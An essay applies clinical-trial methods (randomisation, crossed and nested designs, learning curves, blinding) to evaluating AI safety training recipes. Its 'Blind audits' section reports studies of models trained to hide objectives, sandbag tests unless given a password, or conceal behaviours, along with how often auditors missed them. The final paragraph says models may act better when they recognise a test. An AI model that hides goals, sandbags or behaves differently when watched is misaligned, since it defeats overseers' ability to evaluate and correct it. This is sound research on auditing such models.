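In a crossed design, every implementer carries out every arm. With six developers and 120 runs, it could work like this:

1. Each developer makes 20 copies of its starting model and schedules 20 training runs in ten pairs.
2. For each pair, someone outside the company uses a random number to decide which run gets the recipe and which gets the control. The developer finds out only when the pair is about to start.
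3. An evaluator takes each developer's average failure rate with the control and subtracts its average with the recipe. The difference is the recipe's effect at that developer.
4. The evaluator averages the six effects.

Randomising separately within each developer is called stratification by implementer. It guarantees that developer F, who had the worst results in the original example, contributes ten runs to each arm. If a computer shuffled all 120 runs together, F might end up with 13 recipe runs and 7 control runs, and F's weaknesses would make the recipe look worse. Randomising the runs in pairs also spreads both arms evenly over time, so the recipe doesn't get all the early runs, when the team is still learning.

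Copies of one model, unlike patients, are identical and don't need to be balanced across arms, but engineers, computers and weeks differ. Without randomisation, a team that likes the recipe could give it the best engineer and a quiet week.

Stratifying by implementer is easy to overlook. In *Managing clustering effects and learning effects in the design and analysis*, Conroy, Blazeby and colleagues (2022) reviewed 28 guidance documents for people who design and analyse trials. Six discussed balancing the arms within each hospital, but none discussed balancing them within each surgeon, although the same reasoning applies to both.

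The main weakness of a crossed design is that work on one arm can change how a team carries out the other. A surgeon interviewed in *Surgeons’ and methodologists’ perceptions of utilising an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design* (Cook, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) thought it inevitable that surgeons who learn a new technique will change the way they operate. Similarly, engineers who have spent a month hiding users' opinions from raters may start to remove them from the control comparisons too. The control arm then receives part of the intervention, and the measured effect shrinks. An auditor can catch this by running the same fidelity check on both arms.

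### Nested designs

In a nested design, each developer works in only one arm. A random draw assigns three of the six developers to the recipe and three to the control, and each developer does 20 runs.

Some interventions can only be tested with a nested design, in which each developer works in just one arm. A company can't easily enforce a rule about reward design on some days and not others, and engineers who have taken a course on red-teaming can't forget it for the control runs. A trial of a regulator's requirement also has to be nested, because it randomises whole companies.

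In a nested trial, differences between developers no longer cancel. A team of excellent engineers improves both arms of a crossed trial but only one arm of a nested trial, and with three developers in each arm, the two best of the six will land in the same arm 40% of the time. Measuring each model's fall from its own starting failure rate removes differences in how sycophantic the models were to begin with, but not differences in the developers' skill.

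### How precise each design is

For a nested trial, statisticians first calculate the variance they would expect if all the runs were independent, then multiply it by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per developer and ρ is the intraclass correlation. The invented pilot with developers P to U gave a standard deviation of 10 points between developers and 12 points between one developer's runs, so ρ was 0.41. If results in the control arm vary by as much, the design effect with 20 runs per developer is 1 + 19 × 0.41, or about 8.8. The 120 runs then carry as much information as about 14 independent ones.

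A single run has a total variance of 100 + 144 = 244, and each arm has 60 runs. With a design effect of 8.8, the variance of the difference between the arms is 2 × 244 × 8.8 / 60, or about 71.5, which gives a standard error of 8.5 points. If the recipe does 12 points better than the control in the trial, the 95% interval runs from about −11 to 35. An analyst who ignored the design effect would get a standard error of 2.9 and an interval of about 6 to 18, and would report a clear success that the data don't support.

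For a crossed trial, the variance of the estimated effect is

τ²/J + 2σ²/(Jn)

where J is the number of developers, n is the number of runs per arm at each developer, τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between developers, and σ is the standard deviation between runs. The first term comes from having sampled only J developers, whose true effects differ. The second is the luck left in the runs, doubled because each effect is a difference between two averages. A developer's general level of skill appears in neither term, since it is the same in both arms.

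With τ = 10, σ = 12, six developers and ten runs per arm each, the variance is 100/6 + 288/60 = 16.7 + 4.8 = 21.5, and the standard error is 4.6. The table compares this design with some alternatives, again assuming the trial finds an effect of 12 points. The intervals allow for the small number of developers, as the interval for a seventh developer did.

| Design | Developers | Total runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
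|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, 20 runs each | 6 | 120 | 8.5 | −11 to 35 |
| Crossed, 10 runs per arm each | 6 | 120 | 4.6 | 0 to 24 |
| Crossed, 20 runs per arm each | 6 | 240 | 4.4 | 1 to 23 |
| Crossed, 5 runs per arm each | 12 | 120 | 3.6 | 4 to 20 |
| Crossed, 10 runs per arm each | 12 | 240 | 3.3 | 5 to 19 |

Doubling the runs at the same six developers barely helps. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the standard error only to 4.1, because the 16.7 from the first term would remain. Spreading the original 120 runs over twelve developers works better than 240 runs at six, although twelve willing developers may not exist. A nested trial would need about twenty developers with 20 runs each, 400 in total, to match the crossed trial's standard error of 4.6.

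The first term matters only if the trial aims to predict the effect for other developers. Someone interested only in these six developers can drop it, which lowers the standard error in the crossed trial to 2.2. All these figures are for planning, and they depend on τ, which a small pilot estimates poorly.

### Expertise-based designs

In a crossed trial, the same people work in both arms, but they may be better at one method than the other. Devereaux, Bhandari and colleagues (2005), in *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials*, call the resulting error differential expertise bias. They describe a trial in which specialists in operation A treat 70% of the patients in both arms, and specialists in operation B treat the other 30%. Most patients in the A arm therefore get an expert in their operation, while most in the B arm get a surgeon who seldom does B.

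Suppose two recipes, A and B, are equally good. Each cuts the failure rate by 15 points when a practised team applies it and by 9 when an unpractised team does. If specialists in A do 70% of the runs in each arm and specialists in B do the rest, the average fall is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 9 = 13.2 points for A and 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 15 = 10.8 for B. The 2.4-point difference is entirely due to practice. Stratifying by implementer doesn't remove this difference, because it gives both arms this same mix of specialists.

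Devereaux and colleagues surveyed surgeons in a trial with more than 1,000 patients to find out how uneven surgeons' experience can be. The trial compared two ways of fixing a broken shin bone with a metal nail, one of which involved first widening the canal inside the bone (reaming). Of 139 surgeons, 74 replied. In the year before joining, the median surgeon had done 12 operations with reaming and 2 without. Before taking part, 87% believed that reaming was better. Surgeons reamed the bone in 40 of the 498 patients assigned to no reaming, but skipped reaming in only 5 of the 510 assigned to have it.

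The survey shows that the conditions for bias were present, but not how large the bias was, because Devereaux and colleagues didn't compare outcomes between surgeons with more and less practice in the unfamiliar operation.

Their solution is an expertise-based design, in which patients are randomly assigned to surgeons and each surgeon performs only the operation they already specialise in. Surgeons in both arms are then experienced in their operation and probably about equally keen on it. They also have less reason to switch to the other operation partway through. Devereaux and colleagues also argue on ethical grounds that patients in the shin-bone trial might have hesitated if told that their surgeon could be both inexperienced in the assigned operation and sceptical of it.

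For AI, the cases would be models. A funder with 24 open-weight models could randomly assign each one to a team with a year's experience using either the sycophancy recipe or a rival recipe.

The usual objection is that the two groups of experts may differ in more than their choice of method. Several of the twelve surgeons and trial methodologists whom Cook and colleagues interviewed raised this point. One methodologist would still start with a standard design if anybody could be expert in both procedures, because that design removes the surgeon as a possible source of bias. If the teams that took up the new recipe early also have the best engineers, who would get 5 points more out of any recipe, the trial will overstate the new recipe's effect by 5 points.

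In an expertise-based trial, the teams chose their own method, perhaps years earlier, so any link between skill and choice biases the result. Adding teams doesn't reduce this bias, and the standard error doesn't include it. Random assignment can also give one arm better teams by luck, but the standard error accounts for that luck and shrinks as the trial grows. As a partial check, every team could also carry out a third procedure that they all know, such as ordinary preference training. If the teams using the new recipe do better at that too, some of their lead probably comes from general skill.

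The objection's seriousness depends on the estimand. A company that intends to hire one of these teams will get the method and the people together, so it needs to know their combined effect. A developer that wants its own staff to learn the better method needs to know the effect of the method alone. Devereaux and colleagues warn that surgeons who specialise in the operation that did worse in a trial can't expect better results from switching until they are as skilled in the other operation as the trial's surgeons were.

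Expertise-based trials are also nested, so they need more implementers than a crossed trial. Experts may differ less from one another than developers in general do, which would reduce the number needed. If the standard deviation between teams were 5 points instead of 10, six teams with 20 runs each would give a standard error of 4.6, the same as the crossed trial in the table.

### When to use each design

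A crossed design is the best default when one team can carry out both arms competently and keep them separate. This is usually true when the control is a sham, because a good sham requires the same skills as the recipe. It is also likely when the control is the developer's usual practice, though a team will know its usual practice better than a new recipe.

A nested design with random assignment is right when the intervention changes how a whole company works, or when people can't unlearn it. It needs many more developers, so a researcher who can recruit only six should first check whether some version of the intervention can be switched on and off within each company.

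An expertise-based design suits a comparison between two established methods that need different skills, such as human red-teaming and building classifiers. Cook and colleagues' interviewees mostly agreed. They favored the standard design by default and the expertise-based design for very different procedures that different professionals already deliver. Devereaux and colleagues also limit their proposal to established operations. A newly published method has no experts except its author, so a trial of the author's team against experienced users of a rival method would mostly compare the teams.

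### Learning curves

When a method is new, everyone in the trial may be a beginner. A learning curve is the improvement in an implementer's results as they gain experience. In their more recent paper on trial design, Corrigan and colleagues quote a standard description of the curve with three features: a person's starting level, how fast they improve, and the level at which they stop improving.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a team's first run of a recipe beats the control by 2 points, that the team would eventually reach 20, and that each run closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The effect in run k is then

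20 − 18 × 0.75ᵏ⁻¹

By the tenth run the effect is 18.6 points. The average over all ten runs is 13.2, and it would have been higher if the trial had gone on longer. The control arm doesn't have this problem if it uses a method the team has practiced for years.

One remedy is an entry threshold, which admits only implementers with a certain amount of experience. Setting it is difficult because learning curves differ between people, procedures and outcomes. For keyhole surgery on rectal cancer, *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* (2026) cites one series in which proficiency took at least 50 operations and another in which operating times fell significantly only after 90. One of Cook and colleagues' interviewees said that some people get very good after 10 operations while others need 40, and that surgeons tend to exaggerate how many they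 have done. A threshold based on performance is safer. For the sycophancy recipe, a developer could qualify with one practice run in which no more than 3% of comparisons reveal the user's opinion, the minimum standard the recipe's author had already set.

Another remedy is to exclude a practice period, called a run-in, from the results. In the invented example, leaving out the first four runs raises the average effect from 13.2 to 16.9 points. But this discards 40% of the recipe runs, and the result no longer applies to a developer using the recipe for the first time. Researchers have to fix the run-in's length in advance, because otherwise they could keep discarding bad early runs until the recipe looks good.

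Whatever threshold or run-in the trial uses, it should record how much experience the implementer had at the time of each run. Counting a company's earlier runs is not enough, because the company may be a beginner again if the engineers who did them have left. Corrigan and colleagues make a similar point about surgeons, who may be less proficient if they last did a certain kind of operation five years ago.

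These records let analysts model the effect at each level of experience, as the next trial shows. Conroy and colleagues mention a simpler tool, the cusum plot, which is a running total of how far each result falls above or below a target. The line slopes one way while a team is missing the target and levels off once the team performs as expected, so the team can compare its current results with its past ones.

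The timing of a trial also affects how much learning happens during it. Corrigan and colleagues warn that if researchers test an operation while its inventors are still changing it, the result may soon be obsolete, but if they wait until most surgeons use it, those surgeons will be convinced that it works and won't agree to randomise. Some argue for randomising from the first patient, since nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Conroy and colleagues discuss "tracker" trials, which allow a procedure to evolve and record each change, but think they would be very difficult in practice. Tracker trials might be easier in AI, where researchers can store every training run with the exact version of the code it used.

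### Robotic surgery for rectal cancer

The ROLARR trial used most of these remedies and still ran into a learning curve. It compared robot-assisted surgery for rectal cancer with standard laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery. In both, surgeons work through small cuts but sometimes have to open the abdomen instead. The main outcome was how often this happened, as a measure of how difficult the operation was.

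Laparoscopic surgery was already well established, but many of the hospitals had acquired their first robot shortly before joining the trial. Marshall, Holloway and Brown (2011), in *Statistical issues in the design of randomised surgical trials*, explain how the trial tried to prevent this difference from distorting the result. Surgeons could take part only if they had done at least 30 rectal cancer operations, including at least 10 by each method. Every surgeon did both kinds of operation (a crossed design), and the trial stratified by surgeon so that the two arms were balanced at each stage of a surgeon's learning.

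The entry rule was a compromise, because there was little evidence at the time about how long surgeons take to learn the robotic operation, and a higher threshold would have excluded more surgeons. *Functional outcomes after laparoscopic versus robotic-assisted rectal resection* calls the trial an excellent example of accounting for experience, but it also puts the learning curve for robotic rectal surgery at about 20 to 35 operations and reports that earlier laparoscopic experience doesn't improve performance with the robot. By those figures, a surgeon with 20 laparoscopic and 10 robotic operations could join the trial and still be a beginner with the robot.

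*Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion* (Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues, 2017) reports the main result of the trial, which randomised 471 patients and involved 40 surgeons in ten countries. Surgeons had to open the abdomen in 28 of 230 laparoscopic operations (12.2%) and 19 of 236 robotic ones (8.1%). After adjustment, the odds of opening the abdomen were 39% lower with the robot (odds ratio 0.61). The 95% interval ran from 0.31 to 1.21, so the trial could not rule out that the robot made no difference or slightly raised the odds.

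The trial had less statistical power than its designers had hoped. They expected surgeons to open the abdomen in 25% of laparoscopic operations and planned to detect a fall to 12.5% with a robot. But the rate in the laparoscopic arm was already about 12.5%, so the comparison was based on 47 events.

Surgeons also reported about every three months how many operations of each kind they had done, inside and outside the trial. *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) used these reports to estimate each surgeon's experience on the day of each operation. Suppose a surgeon had done 98 laparoscopic operations by the end of June and three more by the end of September. For a patient treated on day 86 of that 92-day period, the estimate is 98 + 3 × 86/92 = 100.8. An AI developer's training logs could provide an exact count instead of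 an estimate.

As planned, the analysts added this experience to the statistical model and let the robot's effect vary with it. Laparoscopic experience made no noticeable difference in either arm, which suggests the surgeons had already mastered that operation. The robot's advantage varied greatly with robotic experience. The estimates below are for a surgeon with 91 previous laparoscopic operations, the median in the trial.

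| Previous robotic operations | Odds ratio, robotic against laparoscopic | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

In this model, the odds ratio roughly halves each time a surgeon's robotic experience doubles. The robot gives no benefit to a surgeon who has done 30 robotic operations and a large benefit to one who has done 100. The median patient's surgeon had done about 50 robotic operations. On this evidence, the main result compares an operation that surgeons had mastered with one that many were still learning.

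Surgeons with a lot of robotic experience weren't a random sample, so they may have been better surgeons in general. The crossed design makes it possible to check this, because the same surgeons also did laparoscopic operations in the trial. If they were better in general, they should have had to open the abdomen less often in that arm too. The model's estimate showed no sign of this, but it is imprecise. They may still have had a particular talent for the robot and used it more for that reason. If so, more practice would help other surgeons less than the table suggests.

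The evidence that the effect changes with experience is weaker than the "clear picture" Corrigan and colleagues describe. It only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.042), and the analysts also chose the shape of the curve, from eight options for each kind of experience, to fit the data best. There were so few events that leaving out one patient changed the estimated effect of robotic experience noticeably. With that patient, the odds ratio is multiplied by 0.34 for each 2.7-fold increase in experience, and without them, by 0.25. The model also assumes that every surgeon learns at the same rate, because a version that let surgeons differ failed to produce stable estimates. However, the results were very similar when the analysts left out the most experienced surgeons, so a few extreme cases don't explain the whole pattern.

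The two analyses are useful for different decisions. The odds ratio of 0.61 estimates the result a health service would have got by giving robots to surgeons like those in the trial at that time. The odds ratio of 0.27 is a rough estimate of the result it might get once those surgeons have each done 100 robotic operations. A regulator considering a new training recipe would also need to know how many developers would ever do enough runs to reach the better result.

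### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a crossed design to test the effect of giving programmers access to AI tools. That effect clearly depends on the user's skill, although access to AI tools is not a safety intervention. METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

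The tasks took 19% longer with AI tools, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the programmers believed the tools were speeding them up. Each programmer did about 15 tasks, split between the two arms, so a slow programmer raised the times in both. In a nested trial with eight programmers in each arm, a few fast people in one arm could easily have looked like an effect of the tools.

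Differential expertise complicates the result. The programmers had years of practice working on these projects unaided but only moderate experience with AI tools, much as ROLARR's surgeons had more experience with the laparoscope than with the robot. The slowdown is a fair estimate of the tools' effect on such programmers in early 2025, but it doesn't show what the tools could do for programmers who had mastered them.

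*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes another METR experiment, which started in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. Among programmers from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among new recruits, they took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). A commentary, *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), objects to posts that presented the 18% as METR's new finding. The objection is fair because METR considers the data unreliable.

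Participants in METR's experiment increasingly chose what to expose to randomisation. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part because they would have had to do some of their tasks without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks AI tools probably were speeding programmers up by late 2025, possibly by much more for the people and tasks missing from the experiment.

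Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer withholds three of the tasks that AI would help with, AI saves one hour out of the remaining seven, or 14%. Randomisation still works among those seven tasks, and 14% is the correct answer for them, but the estimand has unintentionally changed from the saving across all ten tasks to the saving across the seven.

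The change between METR's two experiments is therefore hard to interpret. The returning programmers went from 19% slower to 18% faster, which could reflect better tools, another few months of practice with them, or a different choice of tasks. Practice and better tools would both be real gains, though only better tools would immediately help a beginner. The choice of tasks probably made the measured gain smaller than the real one.

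A trial of a safety intervention could have the same problem. A developer convinced that a recipe works may refuse to train an important model without it and offer only minor models for the trial. One that finds the recipe troublesome may hold back the models on which it expects problems. To limit this, the developer could list every eligible model before the trial starts, and an outsider could pick from the list at random. If the developer vetoes a choice, it should record the reason and the effect it expected, so that readers can judge in which direction the omission biases the result.

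METR's programmers needed the finished work, but an AI company can train a copy of an important model without the recipe, test it and delete it, so no user has to rely on the unprotected version. The extra training run takes computing power and staff time.

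## Who can be blinded, and to what

Randomisation decides which training runs get the recipe, but anyone who knows the assignment can still treat the two arms differently. An ideal drug trial hides the assignment from everyone until the end. A trial of a training recipe can't do that, because the engineers have to know which procedure they are carrying out. But it can still hide different things from different people, such as which arm a run is in, the test questions or the results so far.

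| Role | What the trial can hide | Common leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Team applying the recipe | Test questions, interim results | Public benchmarks, repeated scoring |
| Team tuning the control | That its arm is the control | Published papers, conversation |
| Assessors, human or model | The arm | The style of the answers, file names |
| Statistician | Which label belongs to which arm | Telltale numbers, such as training time |
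| Model under test | That it is in a test | Artificial-looking scenarios |

### The people doing the work

Surgeons can occasionally be blinded to which treatment a patient gets. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes a trial in which the surgeon inserted a catheter and then handed over to a technician, who delivered radiofrequency energy only to patients assigned to receive it. In trials of a palate implant, the manufacturer prepared the delivery device with or without an implant inside, so the surgeon didn't know which patients got one.

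Both methods separate the surgeon's work from the ingredient that differs between the arms. An AI developer can do the same if that ingredient is a file. One group prepares two datasets, removing dangerous documents from one and random documents from the other. A second group trains a model on each without knowing which is which, so it has no reason to choose settings or look for bugs more carefully in one arm. The blinding lasts until someone in the second group opens the files or notices that one model does unusually badly on chemistry questions.

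This doesn't work when the part that differs is the part that takes skill. Whoever writes the raters' instructions for the invented sycophancy recipe has to know whether the raters will see the user's opinion. But the people running the trial can still withhold the test questions and interim results from that team.

A team that knows the test questions can fit the model to them, either on purpose or by keeping whatever raises the score. It should get practice questions of the same kind while an outsider keeps the real ones, as Chen and colleagues did with hidden held-out tests for their automated researchers. The team still learns a little about the hidden questions from every score it receives, so if it submits a hundred versions and keeps the best, it has partly fitted the model to questions it has never seen. The outsider should therefore score each official run once and withhold the result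 from the team.

Engineers who learn halfway through that the recipe is ahead may lose interest in the control, and if the recipe is behind, they may ask for another month. They need to know whether a run crashed and whether it met the fidelity standard, but nobody in the company needs to see the official scores of the two arms side by side until the last run ends.

If a separate team tunes the control, it doesn't have to know that its arm is the control. The organiser can give each team a document with the procedures and the tuning budget, and leave out the method's name, the theory behind it and the result the sponsor hopes for. In the sycophancy trial, one team would get instructions to remove users' opinions before the raters see the questions, and the other would get instructions to leave the questions alone. This works best before publication, because an engineer who has read the paper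 on the method will recognise it. However, a team that doesn't know the theory may not realise which steps are essential. Blinding is hardly possible in a crossed trial, where the same engineers work on both arms, so the organiser has to rely on equal budgets and an outsider who decides when a run counts as broken.

### Assessors

Assessors can do their job without knowing the arm, so there is rarely a good reason to tell them. Of 52 trials of psychological treatments in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, 44 reported blinded assessors, including all 18 that relied on ratings by an assessor or clinician. Five of those 18 didn't report how they kept the assessors blind, which is a serious omission because a patient can unblind an assessor with one remark about their therapist.

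For a language model, an outsider collects the answers from both arms, removes file names and anything else that identifies the model, shuffles the answers, and passes them to the graders in a single format. The main remaining risk is that the answers themselves reveal which arm they came from. A recipe can make a model overuse a particular phrase, and graders would have recognised the pirate training in the sleeper-agent replication from the first line of an answer. The outsider could have another model rewrite every answer in a neutral style, but that might also remove the flattery the graders are looking for.

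Many evaluations now use a model as the grader. The model has no personal stake in the result, but it still needs blinding because its score could shift if the prompt mentions that an answer came from the "improved" version. The people who write its instructions do hope for a particular result, and if they know which arm each answer came from, they could try several versions of the instructions and keep the one that most favors the recipe. The developer should finalize the instructions using practice answers before anyone sees the real ones, and then have people grade a sample blind to check the model's scores.

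### What unblinded assessment costs

Researchers can measure the bias from unblinded assessment directly when a trial has both blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcome. Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected such trials and found that, for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, assessors who knew which arm a participant was in exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36% on average. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives an interval of 4% to 57% for this estimate.

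Suppose the sycophancy recipe does nothing, and blinded graders would find that the model gives in to the user in 40% of cases in both arms. If unblinded graders lower the odds of that finding by 36% in the recipe arm, they will report a rate of about 30% there, and the recipe will appear to reduce sycophancy by about ten percentage points.

A much larger study, MetaBLIND, which Hróbjartsson also co-wrote, seemed to contradict this. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) examined 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. Each meta-analysis combined blinded and unblinded trials of the same question. The researchers divided the odds ratio in the unblinded trials by the odds ratio in the blinded ones, so a result below 1 means that unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit.

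| Who was unblinded | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors of subjective outcomes | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Patients reporting their own outcomes | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Healthcare providers whose decisions were the outcome | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |

On this scale, the earlier 36% is a ratio of 0.64, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.96. This interval and MetaBLIND's interval for assessors overlap from 0.86 to 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would be consistent with both.

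The two studies also make different comparisons. One compared assessors who judged the same patients and differed mainly in what they knew. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which differ in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that trials run under ordinary conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. If unblinded assessors added 3 points to a treatment's apparent benefit, but the unblinded trials took place in ordinary clinics where the treatment really achieved 3 points less, both groups of trials would report the same benefit and the comparison would not reveal the bias.

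Other problems could also have pushed MetaBLIND towards finding no difference. Some blinded trials lose their blinding along the way, and vague papers are easy to misclassify. Meta-analysts may also be more willing to combine blinded and unblinded trials when the results agree. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and researchers may do so mostly where they expect bias, so 36% could be too high for trials in general. MetaBLIND also found no sign that blinding matters more for more subjective outcomes, which counts somewhat against the view that the bias comes from assessors' judgement.

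A later review of 41 such studies, *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024), supports blinding. It reports a ratio of 0.69 for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, which Wang and colleagues rate as high-certainty evidence, and 0.36 for unblinded patients who report their own outcomes, which they rate as moderate-certainty.

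A trial designer should give more weight to the comparisons within trials, because they isolate the effect of blinding, which the designer can control. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend that trials continue to use blinding where they can. An AI developer can also measure the bias in its own trial by sending a random tenth of the answers to a second group of graders with the arm labels attached, then comparing their scores with the blinded graders' scores for the same answers.

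### The statistician

Blinding the statistician takes almost no effort. An outsider replaces the labels "recipe" and "control" with X and Y, and the statistician makes every choice, such as which failed runs to exclude, before learning which is which. If a recipe does nothing and an analyst tries five independent ways of analysing it, the chance that at least one gives a significant difference at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In a stricter version, the research team writes two conclusions, one assuming X is the recipe and one assuming Y is, before the outsider reveals the answer.

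A blinded statistician can still work out the labels if the data differ in some recognisable way, for instance because recipe runs take longer. Wang and colleagues call the effect of this kind of blinding in medicine uncertain, and *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* couldn't study it in oral health because too few trials had a blinded analyst. Blinding the statistician also can't undo bias that other people introduced earlier, and according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analytical technique can reliably correct for that bias.

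### Checking whether the blinding held

The usual check is to ask people which arm they think they saw. Suppose 30 graders have each marked a set of answers from the recipe arm. Asked to guess the arm, 21 answer "recipe", 6 answer "control" and 3 say that they don't know. Bang's blinding index for that arm is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of people:

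(21 − 6) / 30 = 0.5

The index is about 0 if everyone guesses at random, 1 if everyone guesses correctly and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly. Its standard error here is √((0.7 + 0.2 − 0.5²) / 30), or about 0.15, where 0.7 and 0.2 are the shares of correct and wrong guesses. The 95% interval is about 0.21 to 0.79, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

One arm's index isn't enough to show that blinding failed. If graders expect most answers to come from the new recipe, they could score 0.5 in the recipe arm and −0.5 in the control arm without being able to tell the arms apart. Something like this happened in Moseley and colleagues' knee trial, where 13% to 14% of patients guessed that they had had the sham, whichever procedure they had received. If all the others guessed real surgery, the index was about 0.73 for the patients who had it and −0.73 for those who hadn't, because most patients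 in both arms hoped they had had the real operation and couldn't tell whether they had. An index of 0.5 in both arms would be much more worrying.

Graders can score well above zero in both arms even without a leak. If the recipe works, a grader who sees the model politely correct a user will guess "recipe" and be right, because of the effect the trial is measuring. Researchers can separate this from a leak by asking other graders to guess the arm from answers to ordinary questions, in which the user states no opinion for the model to agree with. If those graders also score well above zero in both arms, the style of the answers reveals the arm.

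### Belief in one's own method

Blind grading can't remove the effect of the extra care that developers take with a model when they believe in the intervention. Psychotherapy researchers call this kind of belief researcher allegiance, and trials that compare two therapies tend to favour the one the investigators prefer. Similarly, evaluations of school programmes tend to report larger effects when the programme's developer runs or commissions them than when they are independent.

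Neither pattern proves that anyone was biased, because believing in a method and being good at it reinforce each other. The surgeons in Devereaux and colleagues' survey mostly preferred reaming the shin bone, and they typically had far more practice at it. If they had got better results with reaming, the cause could have been practice, extra care or the method itself. A school programme's developer may also be better at training teachers and fixing problems, in which case the larger effect could be real but disappear once the developer leaves.

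To separate the effect of belief from that of skill, researchers need some experts who doubt the method and some novices who believe in it. In an invented example, expert teams achieve a fall of 20 points if they believe in the method and 17 if they doubt it, while novices achieve 11 and 8. Skill is then worth 9 points and belief 3. But few people spend years mastering a method they doubt, so a typical study has only believing experts and doubting novices. Its researchers would see a 12-point gap between the two groups and couldn't tell how much of it came from skill and how much from belief.

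A funder can create some of the missing cases by training a team that has no stake in the recipe and paying it the same whatever the result. If the effect then shrinks, the recipe's author may blame the team's inexperience. To prevent this, the author could train the team, watch a practice run, and state in writing before the trial begins that the team is competent.

With adversarial teams, the developers don't have to be neutral. Two rival groups each tune their own method with the same budget, after agreeing on the test and on what result would count against them, and an outsider scores the results. Each method is then developed by people who want it to win, which is also an advantage of an expertise-based design. If the intervention is a safeguard, the opponent can be an attacker. Qi and colleagues hadn't built the safeguards they retested, so they had more incentive than the developers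 to look for weaknesses. Attackers have an allegiance too, and can overstate a break that works once in a hundred attempts, so they should have to repeat their result in front of the outsider.

### Blind audits

AI researchers have already used blinding to test alignment audits, a kind of skilled safety work in which people examine a model for hidden faults. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams searched the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

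This result is encouraging for auditing, but it comes from only four teams. Three succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of similar teams is 19% to 99%. The exercise also included no models without a hidden problem, so it couldn't measure how often a team would report a problem that wasn't there.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added innocent models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, or hid an ability, by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent, but the red team was allowed to give its models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbaggers, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's evidence. The teams first played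 a practice game with easier models, partly to look for gaps in the barriers separating the two sides.

In the real game, the blue team worked for up to 160 person-hours and classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three of the other models as sandbaggers. Still unaware of this result, the team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it classified two correctly, the same number it would have gotten right by labeling all five as sandbaggers.

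After the game, both teams worked together, now knowing the answers, and tried more methods, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that the blue team could have won. A blind team with a deadline can try only a few methods and settings, and it doesn't find out which of them to trust. People who know the answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer. Developers who explain a failed trial after seeing the results are in the same position.

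Human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know what the model was hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent questions a model, then submits ten guesses, and a separate model judges whether any is right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

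The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. The most useful extra tool, which had another model write varied text openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool meant to make the target more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. Targets often admitted to faults they didn't have when this tool was used, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Averaged over the tools, the success rate also varied with how the researchers had trained the target, from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest.

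The agent was blind, but the people who built its tools were only partly blind. They developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models, knowing what each one was hiding, and their results include some of those 12. Every model tested was hiding something, so the benchmark doesn't measure false accusations. Auditing also depends on skill. The auditor here was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better one might get more out of the same tools.

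### The model under test

Patients can distort a trial if they work out which arm they are in. Moustgaard and colleagues note that in trials of alternative medicine with patient-reported outcomes, patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effect by 0.56 standard deviations. A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better for that reason, even though it doesn't hope that a training recipe will work and doesn't need to know that the trial has arms.

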